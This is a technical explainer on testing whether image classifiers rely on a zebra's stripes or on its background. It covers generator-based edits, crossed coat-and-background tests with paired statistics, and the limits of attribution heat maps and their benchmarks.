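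Deleting tokens works well for removing a background, although square patches only roughly follow the outline of a zebra's legs. It works less well for the coat, because deleting the tokens on the flank removes the stripes and the body together, and the experimenter can't tell which mattered. To remove only the stripes, the experimenter still has to paint something in their place.

### Unequal areas

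Suppose that a zebra covers 15 per cent of a photograph and the background covers the other 85. Replacing the whole background lowers the zebra margin by 6, and painting over the coat lowers it by 4. The background edit changed almost six times as many pixels, so its larger effect doesn't show that grass is more informative to the network than stripes. Per percentage point of the frame edited, the margin fell by 0.27 for the coat and 0.07 for the background.

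Both figures can be correct, because they measure different things. The totals measure the effect of changing the whole scene or the whole coat, which is reliance as defined here. The figures per unit of area help to show whether the scene has a larger effect merely because it covers more of the image. An experimenter can check this by changing coat-sized pieces of background in several places. The effects of these changes need not add up to the effect of changing the whole background, since removing grass may affect the network's output only once nearly all of it is gone.

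The choice between total and average relevance also affects published measures. To compare the use of objects and surroundings, Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it. If a heat map assigns 60 per cent of the relevance to the background, which fills 85 per cent of the frame, and the rest to the animal, this ratio is about 0.26. The classifier then appears to concentrate on the animal, although most of the relevance lies outside it.

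### Turning horses into zebras

A generator that can repaint a horse as a zebra seems ideal for testing whether a classifier relies on the animal's coat. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known one, CycleGAN. It learns from separate sets of horse and zebra photographs, without any pairs that show the same animal with both coats.

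CycleGAN trains two generators at once. *G* turns a horse photograph *x* into a zebra picture, and *F* turns a zebra photograph *y* into a horse picture. Two further networks, the discriminators $D_Y$ and $D_X$, learn to distinguish the generated zebras and horses from real photographs. The complete objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}$$

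The first two terms reward the generators for pictures that the discriminators take for real ones. On their own, these terms would allow *G* to turn any horse into any convincing zebra, in a different pose and place. The third term prevents this by requiring that a translation there and back restores the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y\,\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1$$

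The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between pixels, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the photographs. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10, which weights restoration heavily.

This objective has no term for the coat or the animal's outline. The discriminator scores overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, including patches of grass, so *G* can make its pictures more convincing by turning a green paddock into dry savanna. The cycle term doesn't penalize this change as long as *F* can turn the grass green again, because it compares the original horse photograph only with the restored one, not with the zebra picture in between.

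Zhu and colleagues report that when CycleGAN turned a horse into a zebra in one photograph, it also painted stripes on the man riding it. They explain that the training set, 939 photographs of wild horses and 1,177 of zebras, included nobody on horseback. The generator therefore had no examples from which to learn to leave a rider unstriped.

If a classifier's zebra score rises after the generator *G* translates a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra, the horse's new coat may not be the only reason. The experimenter can subtract the original photograph from the translated one to see what changed outside the horse. Copying the original background pixels back undoes those changes but may create a seam. The experimenter can also pass real zebra photographs through *G*. They should come out almost unchanged, so a shift in their zebra margin would suggest that the classifier responds to marks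 left by the generator.

Zhu and colleagues report that CycleGAN often succeeds at changing colour and texture but rarely at changing shape. When they tried to turn dogs into cats, it hardly altered the animals. This limitation helps in a test of coats, because a horse translated into a zebra is likely to keep its long mane and tail. The experimenter can therefore change the coat without giving the horse a zebra's build.

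Many newer image editors accept a mask that marks the part of the picture to change. A mask drawn around the horse's coat keeps stripes off a rider, provided the program leaves everything outside the mask unchanged. Editors that rebuild the entire picture from a compressed version may slightly alter the area outside the mask. Subtracting the original image from the edited one would reveal these changes.

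A mask controls where the editor paints, but not what it paints there. An editor asked for zebra stripes might also shorten the mane or thicken the neck if the mask includes them, so the experimenter should compare the animal's contours before and after the edit as well as checking the pixels outside the mask. Bersch and colleagues needed a person to guide and check the filling for ImageNet-OOC1k in 2026, but they were restoring scenery, so their experience doesn't show how well the editors of 2025 and 2026 paint a striped coat.

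### Test images that one model chose

Researchers often use a classifier to select test photographs. They may keep the ones it labels most confidently, so that accuracy has room to fall, or the ones it gets wrong, to make the test hard. Either way, the test set reflects the cues this classifier uses.

Testing only photographs that a network classifies confidently can wrongly suggest that it never needs the background. One of the toy networks described earlier has a zebra margin of 4S + 4G − 2, where the stripes S and the grassland G can now take any strength from 0 to 1. If the experimenter keeps only photographs with a margin of at least 5, S and G must add up to at least 1.75. Since neither can exceed 1, each is at least 0.75. Removing the grassland then leaves a margin of at least 1, and the network still labels every photograph "zebra". But a rejected photograph with S at 0.4 and G at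 0.6 has a margin of 2, which falls to −0.4 without the grassland, so the network no longer labels it "zebra".

Choosing a model's mistakes distorts comparisons between models. The makers of ImageNet-A kept photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taesiri and colleagues tested several networks on these and on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
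|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 1.75 |
| VGG-16 | 71.37 | 2.69 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45 | 1.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 9.64 |

ResNet-50 has the lowest score on ImageNet-A, below even AlexNet, which scores nearly 20 points lower on ordinary photographs. This result largely reflects how the makers chose the images, so it doesn't show that AlexNet uses more reliable cues.

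Selection also complicates experiments on the same photographs. Enlarging the ImageNet-A images and keeping only the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from near zero to 14.58 per cent. Taesiri and colleagues take this as evidence that the objects tend to be near the centre, and they found the same tendency when they compared crops from nine positions. But a network that starts near zero can hardly get worse, so some of the improvement could come from any change that alters which images it gets wrong.

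Agarwal and colleagues object to CounterAnimals partly because its makers used CLIP's accuracy to separate easy photographs from hard ones. Taesiri and colleagues' ImageNet-Hard has a similar bias against CLIP because it contains photographs that a version of CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops.

An experimenter can choose zebra and horse photographs by the animal's size, the visibility of its coat and the type of setting, and have people judge these features before running any classifier on the images. If the experiment needs images that a network labels correctly, the experimenter should also test a random sample of all the photographs. A large difference between the two results would suggest that the selection influenced the finding.

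### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing a confound from the training photographs doesn't guarantee that the network will use the animal itself. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey on language models, cites work by Li et al. as showing that reducing one shortcut increases dependence on others. This is known in computer vision as the Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

The training rule explains how this can happen. Suppose that a tag and a fence appear in every horse photograph and in no zebra photograph, and leave the animals out of the calculation. Each feature has the value 1 when present and −1 when absent. If both weights start at zero, they grow equally, so each is 3 when the horse's margin over zebra reaches 6. Removing the fence then lowers the margin to 0. If the engineer had deleted all the tags before training, the fence alone would have needed a weight of 6 to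 produce the same margin. Removing it would then lower the margin to −6, and the network would answer "zebra".

Scimeca and colleagues saw a similar substitution in their networks, which relied on size when colour no longer predicted the label. If the tags had been removed from PASCAL VOC, the Fisher vector classifier might have relied more on the hurdles, which it was already using, or learned more about the horses. Which cue replaces the lost one depends partly on how available each one is.

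An engineer who removes a shortcut should test the other cues before and after retraining. The repair can also introduce a new shortcut. If the engineer pastes the horses onto new backgrounds but leaves the zebras in their original photographs, every horse has a seam around it and no zebra does. The network can then separate the two classes by the seam alone.

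## A crossed test of coat and background

Most of the tests described so far change either the animal's coat or the background. A *crossed test* uses every combination of the two, including the two combinations that ordinary photographs rarely show. It requires only a classifier, an image editor and a few dozen photographs.

### Four versions of one animal

The experimenter starts with a photograph of one animal and traces its outline. They then make four pictures, keeping the outline, pose, size and position fixed: a striped coat on savanna, a striped coat in a paddock, a plain coat on savanna and a plain coat in a paddock. They run the classifier on all four and record the zebra margin for each. They repeat this with many animals, placing each one on several savannas and in several paddocks.

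About half of the animals should come from zebra photographs and half from horse photographs. A zebra with its stripes painted out still has an upright mane, so a test built only from zebras would measure coat and background only with that cue present. Using both species also balances the editing, because the stripes are real on the zebras and painted on the horses. The difference in margin between striped zebras and striped horses on the same savannas gives a rough estimate of how much the build matters, but it is less reliable than the other estimates because it compares different animals in different poses.

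These invented figures show what such a test might produce:

| Version | Mean zebra margin | Two-class zebra probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, savanna | 8 | 0.9997 | zebra |
| Striped, paddock | 6 | 0.998 | zebra |
| Plain, savanna | −1 | 0.27 | horse |
| Plain, paddock | −5 | 0.007 | horse |

Let *M*(S,G) be the mean margin, with S for stripes and G for savanna as before. The *coat effect* is the average change in the margin when stripes replace a plain coat:

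$$E_{\text{coat}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([M(1,1)-M(0,1)] + [M(1,0)-M(0,0)]\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(9+11) = 10$$

The *background effect* is the average change when savanna replaces a paddock:

$$E_{\text{background}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big([M(1,1)-M(1,0)] + [M(0,1)-M(0,0)]\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2+4) = 3$$

The interaction has the same form as for the toy classifiers, with margins in place of labels:

$$I = [M(1,1)-M(0,1)] - [M(1,0)-M(0,0)] = 9 - 11 = -2$$

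An interaction of −2 also means that a savanna background adds 2 to the margin of a striped animal and 4 to that of a plain one. The cues are partly redundant, but much less than in the "either" classifier. The coat and background effects are the Shapley values of the two cues, and they add up to 13, the full difference between the margins of −5 and 8. Reporting them as 77 per cent coat and 23 per cent background would hide the interaction.

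### What probability and accuracy hide

With only two classes, the zebra probability depends on the margin alone:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

Changing the background moves this probability by about 0.002 for the striped animal and about 0.26 for the plain one. The background affects the network's output for both animals, moving the margin by 2 for the striped one and 4 for the plain one. Most of the contrast in probability comes from the curve that converts margins to probabilities, which is nearly flat close to 0 and 1.

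The same thing happens when the margins have no interaction. Margins of 8.5, 5.5, −1.5 and −4.5 give the same coat and background effects, and savanna adds exactly 3 to the margin for both animals. The probability changes by only 0.004 for the striped animal but by 0.17 for the plain one. An analyst who used probabilities would report a large interaction that doesn't exist in the margins.

Accuracy doesn't change in the invented example as long as each picture's margin lies close to the mean. The network is then right in all four cases, if a striped animal counts as a zebra and a plain one as a horse. If the margins of plain animals instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, about a quarter of the plain animals on savanna have margins above zero, and the network labels them "zebra". Accuracy on plain animals is then nearly 100 per cent in paddocks and about 75 per cent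 on savanna. With the same spread, accuracy on striped animals stays near 100 per cent in both places.

The stripes keep this network's margin far above zero in both settings, so a test on zebra photographs alone would miss its use of the background, as it would for the "either" classifier.

### Controls for the edits

One useful control is to cut the animal out and paste it back onto its own background. This changes no cue, so any fall in the margin comes from the cutting and pasting. The Mixed-Same images of Xiao and colleagues use a different scene of the same class, so they also include the effect of changing the savanna. If the margin is 9 in the original photograph, 8.5 after re-pasting and 8 on a different savanna, pasting accounts for half of the total loss.

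For the coat, the equivalent control is an unrelated pattern such as dots or plaid. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) show why this control matters in *3DB*. They wrapped three-dimensional models of eight objects, such as a mug and a teapot, in seven animal skins, including a zebra's, and rendered them as realistic pictures. The skins reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy by 90 to 95 per cent on pictures it had classified correctly with the original surfaces. The reduction was about the same for every skin, so it doesn't show that the network recognised any particular one. The network's answers are better evidence of that, because they matched the skin more often than the object.

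Suppose stripes raise a plain horse's margin by 10 points in the crossed test, and plaid raises it by 4. Then 4 of the 10 points could come from covering the horse's coat or from adding any bold pattern, and about 6 seem specific to stripes.

A neutral background helps to show whether savanna raises the margin or a paddock lowers it. If the plain animal's margin is −4.5 on a neutral background, savanna accounts for nearly all the difference between −1 and −5. No background is perfectly neutral, so using several is safer, as Bersch and colleagues did. Their random noise was strongest at low spatial frequencies, as natural photographs tend to be.

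Paddocks and savannas may also differ in clutter. When Leclerc and colleagues rendered a coffee mug in 408 settings, their network recognised it best against skies, fields and mountains and worst indoors and in cities, the opposite of where mugs are usually found. The network tended to be less accurate when the background had more edges. A paddock with rails and a stable has more edges than open grassland, so it could lower the network's accuracy even if it provides no evidence for "horse". The experimenter can count the edges in each scene and choose savannas and paddocks with similar numbers.

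Repeating the background edit on coat-sized pieces, as described earlier, helps to show how much of its effect depends on area.

Finally, people should label the edited pictures without seeing the classifier's answers. They can name the coat pattern and the setting, and say whether the animal's outline matches the original. The experimenter can then discard pictures in which an edit failed or changed something else. *ObjectCompose* (2024), which describes a method for changing only the background, reports this kind of failure in an earlier editing method, LANCE, which did not preserve the object. The experimenter should also record whether people call a striped horse a zebra, but their answer isn't a reason to discard the picture.

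### Counting animals and backgrounds

Margins vary widely between animals. A sharp close-up may have a margin of 14 and a blurred animal in the distance a margin of 3, even with the same coat and setting. The experimenter should therefore subtract the paddock margin from the savanna margin for each animal and average these *paired differences*. Suppose margins have a standard deviation of 4 across animals, but the paired differences have one of only 1. With 25 animals, the standard error of the background effect is 0.2. Comparing 25 animals on savanna with 25 others in paddocks would raise it to 1.1.

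Placing every animal on many backgrounds makes the calculation harder. If 40 animals each appear in ten pairs of scenes, with one savanna and one paddock in each pair, the experimenter has 400 paired differences for a given coat. They aren't independent. One unusually typical zebra savanna, for example, could raise the differences for all 40 animals. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, describes data of this kind with the model

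$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the difference for animal *i* in scene pair *j*, μ is the overall effect, $a_i$ belongs to the animal, $b_j$ belongs to the scene pair, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is what remains. With *R* animals and *C* scene pairs in every combination, Owen's formula for the variance of the mean becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC}$$

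If the standard deviations are 1 for animals, 1.5 for scene pairs and 1 for the remainder, the standard error is about 0.50. Treating all 400 differences as independent gives about 0.10, which makes the result look five times as precise as it is. Increasing the number of animals from 40 to 400 would lower the true standard error only to 0.48, because there would still be only ten scene pairs. Keeping 40 animals and using 40 scene pairs would lower it to 0.29.

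An experimenter who doesn't know these standard deviations can use a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Owen's version draws 40 animals and ten scene pairs separately, both with replacement, and uses every combination of the two draws. If an animal comes up twice and a scene pair three times, their difference counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains for similar data. The experimenter should keep all coats of an animal together, and draw zebras and horses separately to preserve the balance between them.

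Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data, and shows that this one slightly overstates the variance in large datasets. With so few scenes, it can understate the variance instead. In the example it would give a standard error of about 0.48 on average, when the true value is 0.50. If the painted stripes come from a small set of patterns, the patterns are a third source of variation. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to such cases by giving each animal, scene and pattern its own random weight, then weighting each picture by the product of its three weights.

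### Checking the other 998 classes

The zebra margin compares only the zebra and sorrel logits, so in a network with 1,000 classes it does not account for a third answer, such as the "hartebeest" mentioned earlier. Suppose the plain animal on savanna has a zebra logit of 8, a sorrel logit of 9 and a hartebeest logit of 12. The margin is −1, as in the invented table, and the two-class probability of zebra is 0.27, but the network gives zebra a probability below 2 per cent.

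Leclerc and colleagues got such an answer in their experiment with animal skins. The network's most common prediction for the pitcher, across all the skins, was "vase", which matches neither the skin nor the exact object.

The experimenter should record the margin between the zebra and sorrel logits, the rank of each among all classes, and the network's top few answers. The separate logits help show whether the coat raised one class or lowered the other. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it is best to subtract the average of the 1,000 logits from each before comparing pictures.

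### How large a coat change, how large a background change

In this invented example, the coat effect of 10 is more than three times the background effect of 3. This compares one coat change, from full stripes to none, with one background change, from savanna to paddock. Fainter stripes would make the coat effect smaller, and replacing the paddock with a living room might make the background effect larger. The claim that the network relies more on the coat is therefore meaningful only with a description of both changes.

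The strength of an edit can reverse a published conclusion. Burgert and colleagues ranked local shape above texture based on edits that differed in strength. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that separate scores for preserved shape and preserved texture can't fully correct for this difference. In their example, shifting an image by five pixels leaves its category obvious but sharply reduces the shape scores.

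To put different edits on one scale, Jiang and colleagues describe each image by fixed measurements of its local patterns and find the combinations of measurements that best separate 16 categories of unedited images. They then compute *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their Semantic Degradation Index is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

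An SDI of 0 means that the categories remain as separate as before. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them smoothly to weaken shape. At similar SDI values, all five ImageNet-trained CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

This reversal has its own weaknesses. Besides matching the strength of the edits, Jiang and colleagues replaced the earlier experiment's shuffled squares with warping. In a typical condition, blurring also reduced their two measures of shape to 0.79 and 0.57, where 1 means no change, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to changes in shape. They also used the same 800 images to find the best-separating combinations and to compute the original *J*, which probably inflates *J*. Still, their results are a good reason not to rank cues by raw losses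 of accuracy.

A more informative approach is to vary the strength of each edit. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a study of people and vision-language models, changes an object's texture in 20 equal steps by mixing the original picture with a retextured one:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_{\text{original}} + t\,x_{\text{textured}}$$

An experimenter could fade a zebra's stripes into a plain coat in the same way. If fading them by 30 per cent lowers the margin by 3, that matches the average drop from moving the test animals from savanna to paddock. The comparison would still apply only to these savannas and paddocks, but a reader could see how large both changes were.

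Two networks' logits may be on different scales, so their effects may not be directly comparable. Doubling every logit doubles both effects and the interaction without changing any label. The ratio of the background effect to the coat effect, 0.3 here, doesn't depend on this scale, so it is a better way to compare networks tested on the same pictures.

### Generators with separate shape, texture and background

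Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built an image generator that takes a separate class for each of these cues. A user could ask for a sorrel's outline, a zebra's coat and a valley. The system combines the three parts with the formula

$$x = m \odot f + (1-m) \odot b$$

The mask *m* is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it, *f* is a sheet of texture, *b* is the background, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Sauer and Geiger generated all three parts with copies of BigGAN, a generator already trained on ImageNet, and trained each copy further for its part. For the mask, they added a network that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture. They trained the texture generator to imitate a grid of patches from inside the object, and the background generator to make pictures in which the object-finding network detects nothing, so the object gradually shrinks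 and disappears.

Sauer and Geiger mainly used the generated images to train classifiers, so their results don't give the four margins for an ordinary network. Their ResNet-50 had one shared set of features and separate outputs for the shape, texture and background classes. On the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, the shape output had a shape bias of 54.8 per cent and the texture output 16.7 per cent, compared with 21.4 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. The same features can therefore produce quite different shape biases, depending on how each output weights them.

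Adding the generated images to training also reduced the background gap from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, from 78.9 to 80.1 per cent, while accuracy on backgrounds of the right class fell by 2.8 points, from 86.2 to 83.4 per cent. Most of the reduction therefore came from lower accuracy when the background was helpful. This fall would be expected if the network had stopped using the background, but the figures alone don't rule out that it had become worse at recognising pasted objects in general.

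The generator has faults that would matter in a crossed test. Texture sheets for small objects, such as a bird high in the sky, can contain large areas of the surroundings, and backgrounds sometimes retain part of the original object, such as a dog's snout. Sauer and Geiger point out that a new object will cover these remains, but a slender horse might not fully cover those of a zebra.

Rendered scenes avoid these faults because the software stores the animal and the setting separately. *PUG* (2023), from researchers at Meta, Mila and the Université de Montréal, includes PUG: Animals, a set of 215,040 pictures covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, four surfaces, three sizes and four camera angles. The animals include a zebra and a horse, and the backgrounds include grass and dry grass. The surfaces are the animal's own coat, sky, grass and asphalt, so the set has no striped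 horse and can't supply all four versions. But it does have both animals covered in asphalt, which allows a test of outline and background without either coat. Each animal is a single 3D model, so the results can't show how much real zebras or horses vary.

The same researchers trained a ResNet-50 on PUG: Animals using 50 of the backgrounds, and it labelled 80 per cent of the pictures on the other 14 correctly. Accuracy was much lower with 30 backgrounds for training and 34 for testing. A classifier's sensitivity to a new setting may therefore depend on how many settings its training pictures included, even when the animals are identical.

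A companion set, PUG: ImageNet, covers 151 ImageNet classes and changes one property at a time. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly labelled 27.0 per cent of the pictures with changed textures and 29.5 per cent of those with changed backgrounds. The sizes of these changes aren't matched, so we can't tell from these figures which cue the network used more. Changing one property at a time also can't measure interactions between properties. Leclerc and colleagues found one when they varied background and size together. Their network usually recognised an orange at double size, but failed to in one brightly lit mountain scene.

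There is also some evidence that changing an object's surface can make the background matter more. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) examines classifiers built from image generators. These classifiers choose the label that best helps the generator reconstruct a noisy version of the picture, so errors in both the background and the object affect the choice. In tests of background dependence, they lost 15 to 19 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 2 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Altering the object's colour or texture increased the background's share of the reconstruction error. This matches the direction of the invented interaction of −2, in which savanna matters more once the stripes are gone. However, the result comes from an unusual kind of classifier and may not hold for CNNs.

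## What heat maps of important pixels can show

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of a photograph a share of the credit for a prediction. Bach and colleagues used such maps to find the copyright tag on the horse photographs. A map takes seconds to make and needs only one photograph. How the method assigns credit determines what the map can show about whether the classifier used the stripes or the grassland.

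### Integrated gradients and the reference image

The *gradient* of the zebra logit at a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. It describes only the effect of very small changes to the pixel. If a network already has plenty of evidence for a zebra, a small change to one stripe may barely change the logit, so the gradient there will be close to zero.

*Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017, starts from a *reference image*, usually plain black, and gradually turns it into the photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient over all the steps and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, give a formula equivalent to

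$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel *i* in the photograph, $x'_i$ is its value in the reference, and *f* is the output to be explained, such as the zebra margin. The credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*. If the margin is 8 for the photograph and −1 for the black reference image, the credits add up to 9.

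With a black reference, a purely black pixel has $x_i = x'_i = 0$. The first factor is then zero, so the pixel gets zero credit, however strongly the network responds to it. With a white reference, the same happens to purely white pixels.

Suppose a network measures only the contrast between light and dark stripes, with output $f = 10(L - D)$, where $L$ and $D$ are the brightness of the light and dark stripes, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The output is 10 for a coat of pure black and white stripes and 0 for any reference image of uniform brightness.

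| Reference | Credit to white stripes | Credit to black stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 10 | 0 |
| White | 0 | 10 |
| Mid-grey | 5 | 5 |

Every row uses the same network and photograph. The network needs the black stripes to measure contrast, but someone who saw only the first map might conclude that it doesn't use them.

Real stripes are less extreme. With the values used earlier, 40 for dark stripes and 210 for light ones, a black reference gives light pixels a first factor about five times as large as that of dark pixels. A white reference roughly reverses the ratio. The choice of reference also affects comparisons between the animal and its surroundings. With a black reference, a black horse in bright grass gets almost no credit, even if the network recognised it by its body alone, so the experimenter should repeat the calculation with several references. The experimenter should also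 first check how the software processes the photograph, because many programs subtract an average colour, which makes a reference of all zeros grey rather than black.

### Grad-CAM's coarse cells

Grad-CAM assigns credit at the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the photograph to a coarse grid. It computes one weight for each filter and then adds up the weighted responses in each cell:

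$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial z}{\partial F_{ip}} \qquad H_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i a_i F_{ip}\Big)$$

As before, $F_{ip}$ is the response of filter *i* in cell *p*. The zebra logit is *z*, the number of cells is *N*, and $H_p$ is the heat in cell *p*. A ResNet-50 averages each filter's responses over the grid to get its features, so $a_i$ is the zebra weight of feature *i* divided by *N*. The sum inside the brackets is exactly what cell *p* adds to the zebra logit. Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, so its map doesn't show where the scenery lowers the zebra logit.

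For a photograph 224 pixels wide, the ResNet-50 grid has 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Software usually enlarges these 49 values into a smooth image that looks much more detailed than the data. In the side-on zebra described earlier, a leg might be 12 pixels wide, so a cell below the belly would be mostly grass, even if the network was responding to the leg.

Each cell also depends on pixels outside its own square. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, a cell can draw on the whole photograph, although nearby pixels usually affect it more. Heat on the grass beside a zebra may therefore come from a filter that responds to the edge of the striped flank, and heat on the flank may come from one that responds to an animal surrounded by grass. Vision Transformers have a similar problem. Bersch and colleagues found evidence for an object in far more patches than the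 object covered.

### Covering one region at a time

A masking method replaces a region *R* with some filling and records how much the output falls:

$$C_R = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without }R})$$

This measures the effect of an actual change, but the filling can introduce the artefacts described in "Confounds in photographs and in edited images".

Covering one region at a time can also miss cues when either one is enough for the answer. With the "either" classifier from earlier, covering only the coat or only the grassland leaves the answer at "zebra", so both regions get zero credit and the map is blank. For the "both" classifier, covering either region changes the answer, so each gets a credit of 1, although the output can change by only 1 in total. Some methods avoid the blank map by covering many random combinations of regions and averaging the results. Like the Shapley value, these averages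 don't show how the cues combine.

### Why heat on the flank isn't evidence of stripes

An attribution map shows how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's output. On a zebra's flank, the stripes, the black-and-white colouring and the contours of the body overlap or lie next to each other. Two networks that use different cues can therefore produce the same map, so heat on the flank can't show that a network used the stripes.

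A heat map can trace individual stripes even if their arrangement makes no difference to the network's output. For a network that measured only the average brightness of the flank, integrated gradients with a black reference would give each light pixel more credit than each dark one, so the map would show stripes.

Stripes don't cover the whole zebra, so a heat map can sometimes distinguish them from other cues. A plains zebra's muzzle is dark and unstriped, so strong heat there suggests that the network uses something besides stripes. This works only with a method that can separate the muzzle from the striped face beside it, which Grad-CAM often can't do.

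Heat maps of horses are also hard to interpret. A network may label an animal "horse" partly because it has no stripes, but missing stripes have no pixels to highlight. The map can only highlight the plain flank, as it would if the network were relying on a brown coat.

### Using a map to choose what to change

A map is more useful for checking whether the classifier uses the background, because the flank and the grassland are in different places. Heat on the grass suggests that the grass matters, and the experimenter can then replace it and measure the change in the zebra margin. The copyright tag was an ideal case because it sat in a corner, away from the horse.

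*Salient ImageNet* (2021) describes a similar search across many classes. For each class, it separates the network's internal features into core ones, which respond to the object, and spurious ones, which respond to something else. The search found at least one spurious feature for 93 classes. For example, tree branches caused some confusion between the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a bird.

The follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), turns the heat maps of these features into masks and adds noise to the masked regions. It then tests whether the network depends on what is in those regions by checking whether the network's answers change, although the noise also makes the image less natural. In a separate check, the maps marked the same visual attribute across many images for 95.26 per cent of class-feature pairs, so they are a reasonable guide to where to put the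 noise.

Anyone repeating this with zebras and horses should check whether a dataset separates them. RIVAL10, the ten-class dataset behind *A Comprehensive Study* (2022), combines ImageNet's sorrel (a horse) and zebra classes into one "equine" class of 2,663 images. An experimenter would have to separate the two animals before comparing them.

### Tests with known answers

To check an attribution method, researchers need a network whose behaviour they already know. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. Yang and Kim report that some methods still produced maps that looked identical before and after. Such maps can't contain much information about what the network learned.

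These *sanity checks* are especially relevant to zebras because guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, tends to highlight edges whether or not the network uses them. It would probably show a zebra's stripes even for an untrained network, and a viewer could easily take this as evidence that the network uses stripes. A method that passes the check may still be wrong, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

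#### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim built a benchmark called BAM, in which they knew which part of the image mattered more. They cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images of each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, so neither label predicted the other. COCO includes zebras, but their example objects are a backpack, a bird and a dog, and their closer tests use dogs, so the results are not direct evidence about zebras.

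One ResNet-50 was trained to name the objects in the images and another to name the scenes. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to about 10 per cent, which is chance, but replacing the scenes with grey did not reduce it. The scene network showed the opposite pattern.

A good method should put much more heat on the object for the object network than for the scene network. Of the heat-map methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Yang and Kim also trained scene networks on sets in which a dog appeared in one, two or more of the ten scene classes. As more classes included the dog, it became less useful for identifying any of them, and Grad-CAM put less heat on it. Guided backpropagation still highlighted the dog's edges.

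Another test used only the scene network. A pasted object hides useful scenery, so the area it covers should get less heat with the object than without it. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed this test most often.

For the last test, Yang and Kim added a patch that looked like a dog but was tuned to leave the network's logits almost unchanged, so it should have had little effect on the map. Except for Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, most methods gave that region much more heat in over 80 per cent of the images. Integrated gradients was among those that clearly highlighted the dog. Yang and Kim suggest that methods which multiply by the pixel values tend to pick up anything visible in the image, even if it has no effect on the output. The same multiplication put stripes into the map of the network that measured only brightness.

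The plain gradient did well on the last two tests but poorly on the first. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) reports the same kind of disagreement for a wider range of methods and scores, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) expanded BAM to 53 objects and 100 scenes because ten of each seemed too few.

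BAM tests whether a heat map can distinguish an object from a scene. Its objects are at least a third the size of the scene, so even Grad-CAM's coarse cells can locate them. BAM doesn't test whether a map can distinguish stripes from body shape. To test that, an experimenter could train one network on images in which only the coat predicts the label and another on images in which only the body shape does. If a method highlighted the same part of the flank for both networks, its maps wouldn't show which cue each network used.

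#### Newer benchmarks

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) arranges the network so that some parts of the image can't affect the output at all, so any heat there is certainly wrong. It also compares all methods at the same layers, because comparing one method at the last layer with another at the pixels is unfair. Some of Grad-CAM's success in BAM may come from this difference in layers.

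*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses computer-drawn birds of invented species. The software can change a bird directly, which avoids the unfamiliar images that masking produces. A drawn zebra with removable stripes would be just as useful.

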